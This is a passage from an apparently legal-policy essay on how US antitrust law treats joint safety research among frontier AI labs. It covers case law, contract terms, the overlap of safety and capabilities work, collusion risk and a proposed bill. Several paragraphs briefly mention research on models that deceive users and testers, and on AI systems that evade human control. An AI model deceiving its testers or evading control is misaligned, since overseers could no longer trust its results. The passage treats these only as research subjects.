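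The Justice Department urged the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, to apply a similar test in a case about travelling nurses. AMN, a staffing agency, passed assignments it could not fill to a competitor, Aya, which promised not to solicit AMN's employees. In *Aya Healthcare Services v. AMN Healthcare* (Smith, 2021), the court held that the promise was reasonably necessary because AMN might not have shared work with a competitor that was free to recruit its staff. The court refused to add a less-restrictive-means test, saying that it belongs to the last step of the rule of reason, where the plaintiff carries the burden.

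The court accepted the promise, even though it had no time limit, because the companies had made it at the start of their collaboration. The court distinguished a case in which lawyers dissolving their partnership agreed not to advertise in each other's territory, because that agreement came too late to help the partnership succeed. Labs should therefore agree on such terms when they form a project.

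The Seventh Circuit, which had decided *Polk Bros.*, later examined a no-hire clause more closely. McDonald's franchise agreements had barred each restaurant from hiring another's workers until six months after they left. Easterbrook (2023), in *Leinani Deslandes v. McDonald's USA LLC*, said that the clause itself had to help produce the food to count as ancillary, and that appearing in contracts that increased burger sales was not enough. He asked why it covered the whole country when restaurant workers look for jobs locally, and why nobody had linked its length to the time a restaurant needs to recover its training costs. The court left those questions to the trial judge. It also held that ancillarity is a defence, so plaintiffs do not have to disprove it in their complaint.

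Several frontier labs are based in California, where the *Buist* plaintiffs sued and where the labs could rely on *Aya*, but a plaintiff who sued in Chicago would cite *Deslandes*. Even a lab with a good defence might have to hand over internal documents and pay economists before a judge ruled on that defence. Lawyers therefore have reason to choose a narrower term even where the law does not require one.

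The Supreme Court's decision in *Topco* (1972) adds some risk. The Court held that it was per se illegal for small supermarket chains to agree on exclusive sales territories for a shared store brand, although the brand helped them compete with larger chains. *Rothery* treats that decision as effectively overruled. Werden agrees with the criticism of *Topco* but notes that the Supreme Court had never said it was overruled.

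### Decisions that belong to the venture itself

The ancillary restraints doctrine governs what members agree to do outside the venture. From 1998 to 2002, Texaco and Shell sold gasoline in the western United States through a joint company, Equilon, which set a single price for both brands. Service station owners called this price fixing. In *Texaco Inc. v. Dagher* (2006), Justice Clarence Thomas rejected the claim because Equilon was pricing its own products. He wrote that the doctrine did not apply because this pricing was part of the venture's "core activity".

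A safety venture can likewise decide which models to study, which tests to build and what its own reports will say. A plaintiff could still argue that the whole venture harms competition, but could not challenge these decisions as separate violations. Texaco and Shell had stopped competing in the markets Equilon served, whereas the labs would go on selling competing models. The prices and release dates of those models are therefore not the venture's core activity, even if a committee of the venture sets them.

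*American Needle v. National Football League* (2010) concerns whether separate firms have made an agreement at all, which a court must decide before it judges the agreement's terms. The league's teams licensed their trademarks through a jointly owned company and argued that they were acting as a single business. The Supreme Court held that Section 1 applied because the teams remained separate businesses with their own interests. Section 1 would probably also apply to three labs that set up a joint institute, though they could still defend its work under the rule of reason.

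### The terms of a two-year study

Suppose three frontier labs agree to spend two years studying why models deceive users and testers. Each contributes 15 researchers, computing power and access to its models' private reasoning. Together they will build tests that none could build alone and publish the results. The project is legitimate and has a plausible benefit, so whether each contract term can be justified depends on how it supports that work.

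**Confidentiality** is the easiest term to justify. No lab would show its models' private reasoning to two competitors if they could pass it to their product teams, and Taft accepted protecting confidential knowledge as a reason for a restraint. The clause is too broad if it covers everything the labs know about deception, including what they knew before the project. A narrower clause would cover only material that a lab marks as secret, and would let anyone report a serious danger to the authorities. If a court found that the broader coverage was not ancillary, it would probably still judge it under the rule of reason, because secrecy is not a per se offence like price fixing.

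**A ban on training with shared outputs** guards against distillation, as it would in a model access agreement. Werden gives a similar example, in which members of a research venture may not license its results to outsiders who have not shared the cost. The clause should forbid only training that transfers a partner's capabilities, although that line is hard to draw. It should leave each lab free to train deception out of its own models. A plaintiff could describe a total ban as an agreement among three competitors not to improve their products, and the labs could hardly argue that the study required it.

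**An exclusivity clause** would bar each lab from studying deception with anyone else for two years. The labs might argue that this keeps everyone committed. In a case Werden discusses, two payment card networks made that argument, saying that rules barring their member banks from issuing American Express or Discover cards promoted loyalty and cohesion. The trial court found that this was not the networks' real motive and that there was too little evidence of any such effect.

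The three labs would need better evidence to justify exclusivity, and they have less restrictive options. Their confidentiality clause already protects the venture's ideas, and a promise to keep 15 researchers on the project would secure each lab's effort. If exclusivity failed as an ancillary restraint, a court would probably still apply the rule of reason, but it would look closely at how the clause affected the outsiders it cut off. A fourth lab, for example, might be unable to find a partner with a comparable model.

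**A no-hire clause** protects a lab that introduces its best researchers to two competitors. Vinson & Elkins' *Seventh Circuit Revives Former McDonald's Workers' No-Poach Suit* notes that employers often defend such clauses this way. A legal update on Mondaq describes a ruling that accepted no-hire agreements between Saks, a luxury retailer, and brands sold in its stores because the agreements were part of a larger legitimate collaboration.

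A no-poach clause covering all the labs' employees would be hard to defend under *Deslandes*. A narrower clause would cover only the 45 researchers on the project and expire six months after the project ended. It would bar the labs from approaching those researchers, but not from hiring any who applied unprompted.

Even this version could do more harm than the one at McDonald's, because a specialist in AI deception may have only a handful of possible employers. One of the McDonald's plaintiffs lived within ten miles of 517 quick-service restaurants. The labs could not defend the clause by arguing that safer models make up for lower pay, since the Seventh Circuit refused to let benefits to consumers justify harm to workers. If the clause is not ancillary, the Justice Department regards it as a per se illegal division of the labour market. The Ninth Circuit said in *Aya* that the government's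 arguments had considerable merit, but did not decide the point.

**Joint control of publication** can cover the joint report, since *Dagher* lets the labs decide together what it says. A veto over what each lab publishes about its own models or research is a separate restraint. Such a veto could protect secrets and stop one partner from presenting joint findings as its own, but a short review of the kind that suits an access agreement would do both. A court would probably judge a permanent veto under the rule of reason, and the labs would have trouble defending it if it kept customers from seeing an unflattering comparison.

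**A ban on separate research** would require the labs to study deception only through the venture. It has the oldest support of any term in the contract, because Taft approved of partners who promised their whole effort to the partnership. But those partners had combined their businesses, whereas each lab will keep building its own models and will need its own research to make them safe. If all three work only through the venture, they could all rely on the same mistaken assumption, and none could gain an advantage by finding a better method.

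The promise of 15 researchers would protect the joint work just as well. The ban would probably also fall outside the NCRPA, which excludes most limits on members' other research. If a court found that it was not ancillary, the court might treat the ban as an agreement to restrict innovation and condemn it under quick-look review, or even as per se illegal.

**A common safety threshold** would forbid the labs from selling any model that deceives testers in more than, say, 2% of trials. This could give the tests more influence, but the researchers can build and run them whether or not the labs agree to the threshold. Werden makes a comparable point about two companies that share an online ordering system. They can share it without charging the same prices, so a price agreement would almost certainly not be ancillary.

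A recommended score would be a narrower term than a binding threshold. Holland & Knight discusses a similar restriction, capability checkpoints that a model must pass before further development or deployment, as coordination that invites antitrust scrutiny. If a court treated the threshold as an agreement separate from the joint project, the labs could not be sure that the court would apply the rule of reason.

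### Holding releases until the tests end

The contract's final term bars each lab from releasing a new model until the venture has finished testing it, which takes about six weeks.

The labs' best argument is that the venture needs time with a model before launch, because tests after release cannot protect people who have already used it. A lab may refuse to give the venture that time if a competitor can skip the tests and launch six weeks earlier. The promise to hold releases removes that fear, much as the product restrictions in *Polk Bros.* made the appliance chain willing to build beside a possible competitor. Under *Aya*, the labs need not prove at this stage that no less restrictive term would have worked. The hold also ends when the tests do, whatever they find, so each lab remains free to set its own prices and decide what to sell.

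The labs could also argue that AI is a special case, although *Professional Engineers* makes that hard to argue. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) suggests the argument may have merit, because AI's risks fall mostly on people who are not party to any transaction. The six-week hold is also milder than the pauses Felstead considers, since a bad result would not extend it.

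The strongest objection to the launch hold is that it restricts products the venture neither makes nor sells. If the developer hands over an unreleased model early enough, researchers can study it for six weeks without any promise about its launch. The promise adds only protection against a competitor that launches first, which is the same protection from competition that the pipe makers sought in *Addyston Pipe* (1898).

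*PolyGram v. FTC* (2005) gives this reply some support. Two record companies had each released an album by the Three Tenors, a trio of opera singers, and formed a venture to sell a third. They agreed not to promote the older albums when the new one came out, and argued that this would stop the older albums from free-riding on the new one's publicity. By Werden's account, the appeals court rejected that defence because the agreement restrained the companies outside the venture. It also doubted that consumers benefit from a new product that can succeed only if its makers restrain competition from older ones.

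Werden does not read *PolyGram* as a ban on every limit outside a venture, since under *Dagher* the ancillary restraints doctrine applies specifically to such limits. The labs could also argue that a pause protects a test, not sales. But the agreement in *Polk Bros.* gave customers new stores, while a pause would make them wait for a model that its developer may be ready to sell. The case against the pause therefore seems stronger, and the labs would have the burden of overcoming it. They would also struggle to deny the agreement because, as Felstead observes, the commitments and checks that make a pause effective help a plaintiff prove that the labs agreed to it.

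If the hold is not ancillary, a court could condemn it as a per se illegal output restriction and award treble damages, even if it approved of the rest of the study. Under Werden's approach, a court would weigh an ancillary restraint together with the venture it supports, so even an ancillary hold could make an otherwise lawful study illegal if the hold were harmful enough.

A narrower term could give the testers time without giving the labs control over each other's launches. Each lab would choose its own release date and deliver the model to the venture 30 days earlier. It could then launch on that date even if the tests were unfinished or had gone badly. The testers would have to keep the date from their labs' product teams, and a lab that finished a model at the last minute might still have to wait. But the labs would be promising to share models for research, which is the purpose of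 the venture. Holland & Knight similarly distinguishes labs that agree to slow down together from labs that invest jointly in safety research while setting their own timelines.

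## Where safety research overlaps with capabilities research

Many techniques that make a model safer also make it more capable or easier to sell, so a contract can limit a joint project to safety research and still leave the partners free to improve their products. Capabilities research is meant to make models do more, or do it better or more cheaply. The same experiment can serve safety or capabilities, depending on who uses the results.

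A court learns little from the label "safety" research. As AI Central observes, a plaintiff does not have to show that the safety rationale is insincere, because courts applying the rule of reason look at effects on competition. The label is also an unreliable guide to the science. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers often count work as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it. Companies under regulatory scrutiny and researchers applying for grants also have reason to describe ordinary improvements as safety work. A lawyer needs to know what the partners learn from the work and what it improves.

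### Training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is an early and well-documented example of the overlap. People rate a model's answers, and researchers train a second model to predict the ratings. They then train the original model to give answers that the second model predicts people will rate highly. The same method can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests or to write clearer emails, depending on which answers the raters prefer.

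*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) describes how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) developed at OpenAI, where Christiano started full time in 2017. He saw RLHF as a basic step that researchers had to take before working on harder problems of supervising AI. A team that formed in 2018 applied it to language models and finished its first project in 2019. After a follow-up paper, the method seemed ready for commercial use, and some of the team began putting it into products, so a project accurately described as safety research became product engineering.

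People still disagree about how much RLHF contributed to the success of ChatGPT. In a comment on Christiano's essay, Oliver Habryka calls it the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guesses that ChatGPT did as much for capabilities research as $10 billion of investment. Christiano replies that the chat format and easy access mattered much more, and that training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He guesses that his own work at OpenAI made powerful AI arrive perhaps a few days sooner. Even Christiano, who is judging his own work, accepts that RLHF makes models more useful.

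If two labs did this work together today, their instructions to raters would show each lab what the other thinks customers want. Either lab could also use the shared ratings to improve its own product. A project limited to dangerous requests would reveal less.

### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers look inside a model for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to concepts such as factuality or intent. They have traditionally used features to monitor a model or steer its answers. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) use them to train the model. Their system identifies possibly false claims in an answer, then uses features as the reward in reinforcement learning, so that the model learns to correct itself when it is unsure. The same features can also guide the model when it uses extra computing power to answer a question.

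A model that invents fewer facts is safer in a hospital and a better product almost everywhere else. Researchers can also turn a monitoring tool into a training method without discovering anything new about the model. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a post on a Stanford website, credits numerous fundamental improvements to sustained study of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the words in its input to each other. But the post counts informal analysis as interpretability, which makes the overlap look larger than it would under a narrower definition.

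Interpretability research also tends to require closer access than other safety work. A tester can find a jailbreak through an API, but a researcher looking for features usually needs the model's weights or internal activity, which could show a rival something about how the developer built the model. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) recommended interpretability research that focuses on risk assessment and auditing. That narrower aim would suit a joint project because the labs could build an inspection tool together and each run it privately on its own models.

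### Dangerous-capability evaluation

Safety evaluations can overlap with capabilities research even though they do not change the model. Testers choose a threat such as a cyberattack, write tasks that an attacker would have to complete, give the model suitable tools, and compare its performance with a threshold. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends that reports document the exact system, the test environment and how the testers drew out the model's abilities. Outsiders need those details to judge the result, but a competitor could use some of them to get better performance from its own models.

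Even a model's score on a safety test can be commercially sensitive. Ren and colleagues ranked 26 chat models by general capability and by knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. The correlation between the rankings, where 1 is an exact match, was about 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. A lab that saw a rival's biology score before launch could therefore have made a fair guess at the new model's general capability. The link may be weaker now if developers train their models to withhold such knowledge.

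Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows that a dangerous capability can also be valuable. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that the model had significantly greater cyber capabilities, and that such advances have increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Anthropic formed a consortium, Project Glasswing, to use the model to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. According to AI Central, members get exclusive access to the model, and an analysis in ProMarket argued that the arrangement could violate Section 1. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) states more generally that systems able to find software vulnerabilities can strengthen both defence and attack. Labs that jointly test for this ability will learn about both a risk and a potential product.

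### Safety research by AI agents

AI agents can now do some safety research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked teams of five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten faults in a small open model, one at a time. The faults included deception, sycophancy and weakness to jailbreaks. Each agent read earlier research and proposed a training method. After a monitor approved its code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on several safety benchmarks, and the agents could study each other's scores and code before trying again.

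For all ten faults, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The agents also beat the best human proposal on each of the seven faults for which 28 experienced researchers had offered ideas. The comparison favours the agents because the humans could not revise their proposals, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

In an early test on a commercial model, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an unfinished version of the stronger Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of around 2,400 training examples that brought the unfinished model's alignment score to 65%. The version Anthropic released after full training scored 72%.

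The agents work towards whatever score the researchers choose, so a lab could replace the safety benchmarks with coding tests and use the same system to look for ways to improve a model's programming. The researchers rejected methods that significantly lowered performance in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but they did not reject methods that raised it, so the results do not show that the methods leave capabilities unchanged.

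Automation may help capabilities research more than safety research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that safety research may be harder to accelerate because safety is harder to measure. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose faults that already had benchmarks, and caution that their results may not extend to work that is hard to supervise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automating such work could produce systematic errors that neither humans nor agents notice, leaving a lab wrongly confident that its model is safe. If two labs built a shared system for safety research, they might therefore get faster and more reliable gains from it in coding than in safety.

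### Can anyone separate the two?

Some critics think that safety work commonly advances capabilities, but much of their evidence comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Habryka makes this argument about ChatGPT, and an online list, *compendium of problems with rlhf*, includes "capabilities externalities", or side effects that make models more capable, among the method's problems. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) also uses RLHF as its example, but claims only that some safety techniques have such effects.

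Ren and colleagues found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they studied correlated strongly with general capability. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, which measures how well answers match human preferences, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of only 0.68 with each other. A lab can therefore raise many "safety" scores by building a larger model. But the study does not show that safety research makes models more capable, because greater capability may instead be raising the safety scores.

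The same data also support the view that some safety work is separable from capabilities work. More capable models were no better at resisting jailbreaks and were more sycophantic, so developers could not expect to fix those faults just by making their models more powerful. Ren and colleagues want to define safety research by such measurements because they found that plausible arguments were poor at predicting which benchmarks would track capability. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so labs would need to repeat the measurements on current ones.

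The *Singapore Consensus* relies on expert agreement instead. It says that certain safety advances give a company little competitive edge and compares them to the aviation safety information that Boeing and Airbus share, but it makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property. The contributors included the head of the Frontier Model Forum and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all of whom have an interest in showing that rivals can safely cooperate.

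The document cites Bucknall and colleagues when it lists risk evaluations among the promising areas for cooperation. But they considered evaluations harder for rivals to cooperate on than research on verifying claims, such as how much computing power a developer used, or writing shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Those two kinds of work mostly confirm or organise what the parties already know. The paper concerns rival countries, but the reasoning also applies to companies that want to protect their technical secrets.

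Other researchers accept that the two kinds of work overlap and compare how much each project contributes to safety and to capabilities. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* uses this comparison to decide what researchers should release. Christiano argues that safety research accounts for only a small part of capabilities progress, because few people do it and they are not trying to speed up AI. Comparing the two contributions is more realistic than looking for a clean boundary, but nobody has a reliable way to measure them. Even for RLHF, one estimate of the contribution to capabilities is a few days of progress and another is the equivalent of $10 billion. A joint project could at least test its models for safety and capability before and after training, and report capability gains as well as losses.

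An antitrust court would not decide a case by weighing safety gains against capability gains. People debating AI risk often count a capability gain as a harm, but under the rule of reason it usually counts as a benefit because customers get a better product. A project that improved capabilities far more than safety could therefore be lawful, and an agreement among rivals to withhold their models could be illegal even if it improved no capability.

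### Five questions about a project

Two labs studying why their models invent facts might build a detector that anyone can use to check a finished model, or they might develop a method for training their next models. Both projects are safety research, but a lawyer would see them quite differently.

| Question | Shared detector | Shared training method |
|---|---|---|
| What is the purpose? | To measure how often models invent facts | To reduce invented facts in future products |
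| What do the labs exchange? | Test questions and results from public models | Internal features and details of training |
| How will they probably use the results? | To check finished models | To train new ones, perhaps for other tasks too |
| Who receives the results? | Safety testers, then the public | Researchers who train each lab's products |
| Does publication remove the private advantage? | Largely, if the labs release the detector when they start using it | Only in part, because the labs keep their practical experience |

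The purpose should specify a particular fault and what would count as success. "Improving reliability" is too vague because it could describe almost any work on a model. Christiano similarly says that researchers should justify an RLHF project by showing how it addresses important failures.

The history of RLHF shows why the labs also need to consider unintended uses of their research. An engineer could ask whether a product team would want the results even if they had no safety benefit. If it would, the lawyer should assume that the team will eventually use them, unless the labs prevent this with firewalls or limits on how the results may be used.

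It also matters whether both labs gain equally. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish research that advances AI everywhere from research that helps one rival catch up with another. If a leading lab contributes its training methods and a weaker lab contributes only test questions, the weaker lab may gain far more. That could increase competition by strengthening a challenger, but it also makes the leader's reasons for agreeing, and what it received in return, more important to know.

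Publication helps most when outsiders can use the work. Chen and colleagues released their code and benchmarks, so other developers can build on the system. A paper that described the results but left out the training data would give them much less to build on.

Labs sometimes have a good safety reason not to publish. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* recommends restricting the initial release of work that could greatly advance capabilities. If two leading labs followed this advice together, they would keep to themselves the findings that could most improve their products. They should record the danger that justifies the delay and set a date for reviewing the delay, so that they can later show they were not just protecting a shared lead.

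### Why overlap is not an offence

Improving a product together is not in itself a restraint of trade, and the NCRPA covers joint research whether it aims at safety or better performance. Two labs could lawfully develop a new training method together, with each then using it to build its own competing models.

Joint capabilities research needs closer review than joint safety research, because capability is much of what frontier labs sell. If two leading labs combined their research on coding, customers might lose one of the few independent efforts to build a better coding model, and each lab would learn a lot about the other's next product. A shared collection of known jailbreaks would pose less of that risk, though it could affect how much each lab invests in its own safety work.

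If the labs' NCRPA notification describes a project as "AI safety" research and they then use the project to train commercial models, they could lose the limit on damages for that training. They would be better off describing the technical work and admitting that it may improve their products, since they could also cite better products as a benefit in their defence.

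## How coordination can spread beyond the research

Two labs can run a lawful research project and still end up competing less on products that the research never touches. Antitrust lawyers call this spillover, meaning coordination that spreads from a permitted joint project to matters on which the firms should compete, such as prices and release dates. (Economists often use the same word for research benefits that leak to rivals, which is a separate subject.)

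### How regular contact can soften competition

Labs that test each other's models every month need a timetable, which can reveal their commercial plans. If one lab asks for a large block of testing time in March, the other can guess that a launch will follow. The computing power a lab contributes suggests how much it can spare from training, and a researcher who suddenly leaves the project has probably moved to more urgent work. Mondaq lists model capabilities, release timing and training investment among the subjects that are closer to being competitively sensitive than reports of attacks or vulnerabilities. A joint project can reveal something about all three even if nobody discusses products.

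Suppose two labs could each launch a model in May, but both would earn more by waiting until July. Each plans to launch in May only because it fears the other will launch first. While working together on safety research, each sees signs that the other would also rather wait. Both can then delay until July without promising each other anything, and customers get the models two months later.

This kind of restraint often breaks down because one company can gain by launching early or cutting its price. A joint project can discourage that because the other members can threaten to expel the company. Suppose an early launch would earn a lab an extra $100 million. If its rivals responded by competing harder, the lab might lose $15 million a year for five years, or $75 million in all, so it would still launch early. If they also expelled it from a research venture that was worth $10 million a year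 to the lab over the same five years, it would lose $125 million in total and would do better to wait. The threat is strongest when a lab cannot do the research alone, which is also when the joint project has the best justification.

*Collusion through Joint R&D* (Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts, 2010) reviews theoretical work on this kind of punishment and on two other ways ventures might help firms collude. Sharing research can make the partners' costs more alike, which makes an agreement on prices more stable, and a venture can let firms signal that they are willing to cooperate. *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* (Sovinsky, 2022) cites two models with different results. In one, developing a product jointly makes collusion less stable. In the other, limits on ventures have little effect because firms can share technology in other ways, such as licensing.

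### Learning a date and agreeing on one

A lab might infer a rival's launch plans from its testing request and move its own launch in response. The new date does not in itself violate Section 1, because the labs made no agreement about launches. But they did agree to exchange information, and a plaintiff can challenge that exchange under the rule of reason if it harmed competition.

If one lab says it will wait until July to release its model and the other replies that it will too, they have agreed on when to release. That agreement carries the same per se risk as a coordinated pause, even if they made it during a meeting about safety.

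### Did earlier research ventures help firms collude?

Collusion is hard to study because successful cartels stay hidden. Two lines of research have looked for indirect signs of it among American ventures that registered under the NCRPA or its 1984 predecessor.

Sovinsky uses a change in how the Justice Department treated cartel members who confessed. From 1993, the first company to report a cartel automatically escaped prosecution if no investigation had begun, and so did its directors, officers and employees. In 1994 the department offered similar protection to individuals who came forward on their own. These changes gave cartel members more reason to fear that a partner would report them, but did not make joint research less useful. If firms joined ventures only for the research, the policy should not have affected how often they joined.

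Sovinsky combined registrations from 1986 to 2001 with financial data on publicly traded firms and estimated each firm's probability of joining a venture, allowing for its size, cash and research spending. After the change, that probability fell by an average of 41% among computer and semiconductor makers, 34% among telecommunications firms and 33% among petroleum refiners. The size of the drop depended heavily on how she defined the market, ranging from 21% to 90% for computers and semiconductors.

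Sovinsky found no significant effect of the new policy on research spending or patents, which supports her assumption that it mattered only for collusion. The 1993 extension of the NCRPA to joint production should also have encouraged firms to form more ventures. But the dot-com boom and the reorganisation of the telephone industry happened at about the same time, and she warns that her estimates may partly reflect such events. She also had to assume end dates for the ventures, because firms do not report them.

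The results also have an innocent explanation. Antitrust fines rose sharply in the same years, and a firm that isn't colluding may avoid regular meetings with rivals when a mistaken accusation could bring a larger fine. Sovinsky concludes only that the results are consistent with ventures serving at least partly to help firms collude.

The several versions of this research should count as one study. Goeree and Helland (2009) wrote the first version under the same title, and Sovinsky formerly published as Goeree. A later draft by Sovinsky and Helland estimated drops of 33% for computers and semiconductors, 34% for telecommunications and 27% for petroleum, so two of the three estimates later rose.

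Duso and colleagues looked at market shares instead. Members should gain share from outsiders if a venture makes them more efficient, and lose share if they use it to collude by restricting output to raise prices. The researchers started with 785 ventures registered between 1985 and 1999, matched members to financial data where they could, and compared those members with other firms in the same industries. They estimated the cumulative effect of membership over three years.

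| Type of membership | Change in market share, in percentage points | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any venture | +0.2 | No |
| Ventures without direct competitors | +3.4 | Yes |
| At least one venture with a direct competitor | −0.2 | No |
| Small network of competitors | +0.4 | No |
| Medium network | −0.9 | Weakly |
| Large network | −2.8 | Yes |

A firm's network here is the share of its direct competitors that it meets across all its ventures. In 1999, for example, Chevron met nine of its 31 competitors through several ventures, but no more than five in any one venture. Duso and colleagues estimate that collusion becomes likely once a firm's network exceeds 18%. About 29% of the firms that met competitors in ventures had exceeded that threshold at some point.

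Large networks might also lose share because they are badly run, but the researchers found that large networks of firms that did not compete with one another gained share. That makes bad management a less likely explanation, but the researchers still inferred collusion without observing prices or conversations. Their test can also miss collusion when cost savings are large enough to keep the members' shares up. The figures come from the working paper. The published version, *Collusion Through Joint R&D* (Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts, 2014), uses the same test and again reports robust evidence about large networks.

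Both lines of research rely on the same register of ventures and the same kind of financial data, so they support each other less than they seem to. Together they give good reason to suspect that some ventures among competitors helped firms collude, but they do not show that most did. Duso and colleagues found no significant average loss of market share, even among ventures that included competitors.

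The 18% threshold would make a poor rule for AI because the typical industry in the study had 34 firms. If six labs compete at the frontier, a lab that works with just one of the others is already working with 20% of its competitors. The finding about networks is more useful because it suggests that a lab's lawyers should count all its contacts with rivals together. A lab might belong to the Frontier Model Forum, help build a shared benchmark and test a competitor's models, with the same few people attending all the meetings.

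### How courts and agencies find spillover

Plaintiffs seldom have a signed promise to delay a product, so most cases depend on circumstantial evidence. Under *Twombly*, a complaint must allege facts that suggest an agreement, not just parallel conduct. To reach trial, plaintiffs need evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the defendants acted independently, as the Supreme Court held in *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986). Regular meetings show only that rivals had an opportunity to conspire. The case is stronger if a lab changed its plans soon after a meeting, did something that made commercial sense only if its rivals did the same, or gave a false reason for the change.

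Exchanging information can itself violate antitrust law. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes had told each other, on request, the latest prices they had quoted to particular customers. They had not promised to charge those prices, but the Supreme Court held that the exchange was illegal because it had stabilised prices in a market with few sellers. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Court explained that such exchanges are not illegal per se, and that their legality depends on the structure of the industry and the nature of the information.

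In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court applied this approach to pay, allowing an employee's lawsuit to proceed against oil companies that had exchanged detailed salary data. Courts worry most about nonpublic information that identifies a particular company and is current or concerns the future. A rival's launch month fits that description, as would a list of what each lab pays its safety researchers.

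Such evidence is easy to overstate, as another oil case shows. Duso and colleagues write that in 1990 the antitrust authorities found six oil companies guilty of sharing price information. In the decision they cite, the appeals court held only that a jury could infer an agreement from the evidence, and sent the case back to the trial court.

The federal agencies can demand documents and testimony before they bring a case. They also rely on cartel members to report each other, which is why the 1993 leniency policy mattered. Sovinsky writes that leniency applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. In a cartel among makers of graphite electrodes, the first company to confess paid no fine, the second paid $32.5 million, and the third paid $110 million. A lab whose staff had agreed on prices with a rival would therefore have a strong reason to report the agreement quickly.

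Private plaintiffs usually have to survive a motion to dismiss before they can see internal documents. They can then demand emails, chat messages, calendars and drafts, and question employees under oath. If the *Buist* plaintiffs reached that stage, they could ask what executives said about release dates during safety talks.

### What internal controls can stop

Companies that need to share sensitive data often use a clean team, a small group that sees the raw information and passes on only what others need. Its members may be outside experts or employees with no role in pricing, product planning or launches. A clean team could read a rival's full test results and tell its own lab only that a particular attack works. But members still remember what they saw when they move to another job, and even a filtered report can reveal something if it is marked urgent.

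Separating safety staff from product staff applies the same idea to the whole company. Safety researchers may discuss test results with rivals but stay out of meetings on prices and launch plans. Full separation is hard at a frontier lab because safety staff often help decide whether the lab's models are ready for release, and someone senior has to hear both the safety findings and the business case. Separating staff also doesn't prevent the chief executives of rival labs from talking to each other directly.

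**Aggregation** hides individual figures in a combined one, but works badly with few participants. If two labs learn that their average spending on a project is $60 million, the lab that spent $50 million knows that the other spent $70 million. With three labs, each can still work out what the other two spent together. In health-care survey guidance that they withdrew in 2023, the federal agencies accepted statistics that combined data from at least five providers, none contributing more than 25%. The frontier labs might struggle to meet that standard.

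The same guidance called for data more than three months old. Delay works well for spending and staffing data, since last year's figures reveal less about next year's plans, but a lab needs to know about a new jailbreak before attackers use it. It is better to send safety warnings at once and leave out anything about the product's schedule. Delay also cannot hide a regular pattern, such as a lab always launching six weeks after its final tests.

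A lawyer at a meeting can keep the discussion to the agenda and stop someone who mentions a launch date, but cannot hear what researchers say at dinner. The lawyer's presence does not make an unlawful agreement lawful. It also does not make the whole meeting confidential, since legal privilege protects requests for legal advice and the advice itself, but not ordinary business talk.

Audit logs record who opened, copied or forwarded a file. They discourage misuse and can help a lab prove that its product managers never saw a rival's report. But they don't record what people remember or say aloud, and if the managers did open the file, plaintiffs can use the logs to prove it.

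These controls limit what people know, so they work best against accidental disclosure and do little to stop executives who want to coordinate. Separate launch decisions, with dated records of the reasons, are better evidence that each lab acted alone.

### The Banks–Schiff purpose test

Unlike the rule of reason, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, the bill by US Senators Banks and Schiff, would protect some cooperation based on the companies' purpose. Companies could exchange information or assistance in good faith for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing certain AI security risks. These include theft or distillation by hostile countries, help with biological or cyber weapons, disruption of critical infrastructure, and AI systems that evade human control. Sycophancy or ordinary factual errors would probably not qualify.

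The bill defines "exclusive" more loosely than everyday English does, allowing other purposes as long as they make up "not more than an insubstantial part of the relevant action". A lab could therefore benefit commercially from a safety exchange without automatically losing protection. A court would have to decide how much is insubstantial and what counts as the "action", since one commercially useful line may be a trivial part of a 60-page report but would be all of the action if sent in a separate email.

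The bill would require a lab that receives information to use it for a security purpose and to have "reasonable internal controls" to limit other uses. It does not name any controls, but clean teams and audit logs would be obvious candidates. The controls requirement is the bill's main protection against spillover, because a product manager could still read a rival's results even if the lab received them for a sincere security purpose. It applies only to the recipient, so the lab that sent the information could stay protected even if the recipient misused it.

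The companies would also have the burden of proving that they more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose. That would encourage labs to record their reasons in advance, but they might have to go through expensive discovery before a judge accepted the defence.

The bill's protection for sharing explicitly does not permit price fixing, dividing markets, monopolization, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. The list omits release dates, computing power and staffing, which is a significant gap because frontier labs compete on how soon they release better models as well as on price. Much of the gap would close if the list also included launch plans, except where companies have notified the Justice Department of a coordinated delay.

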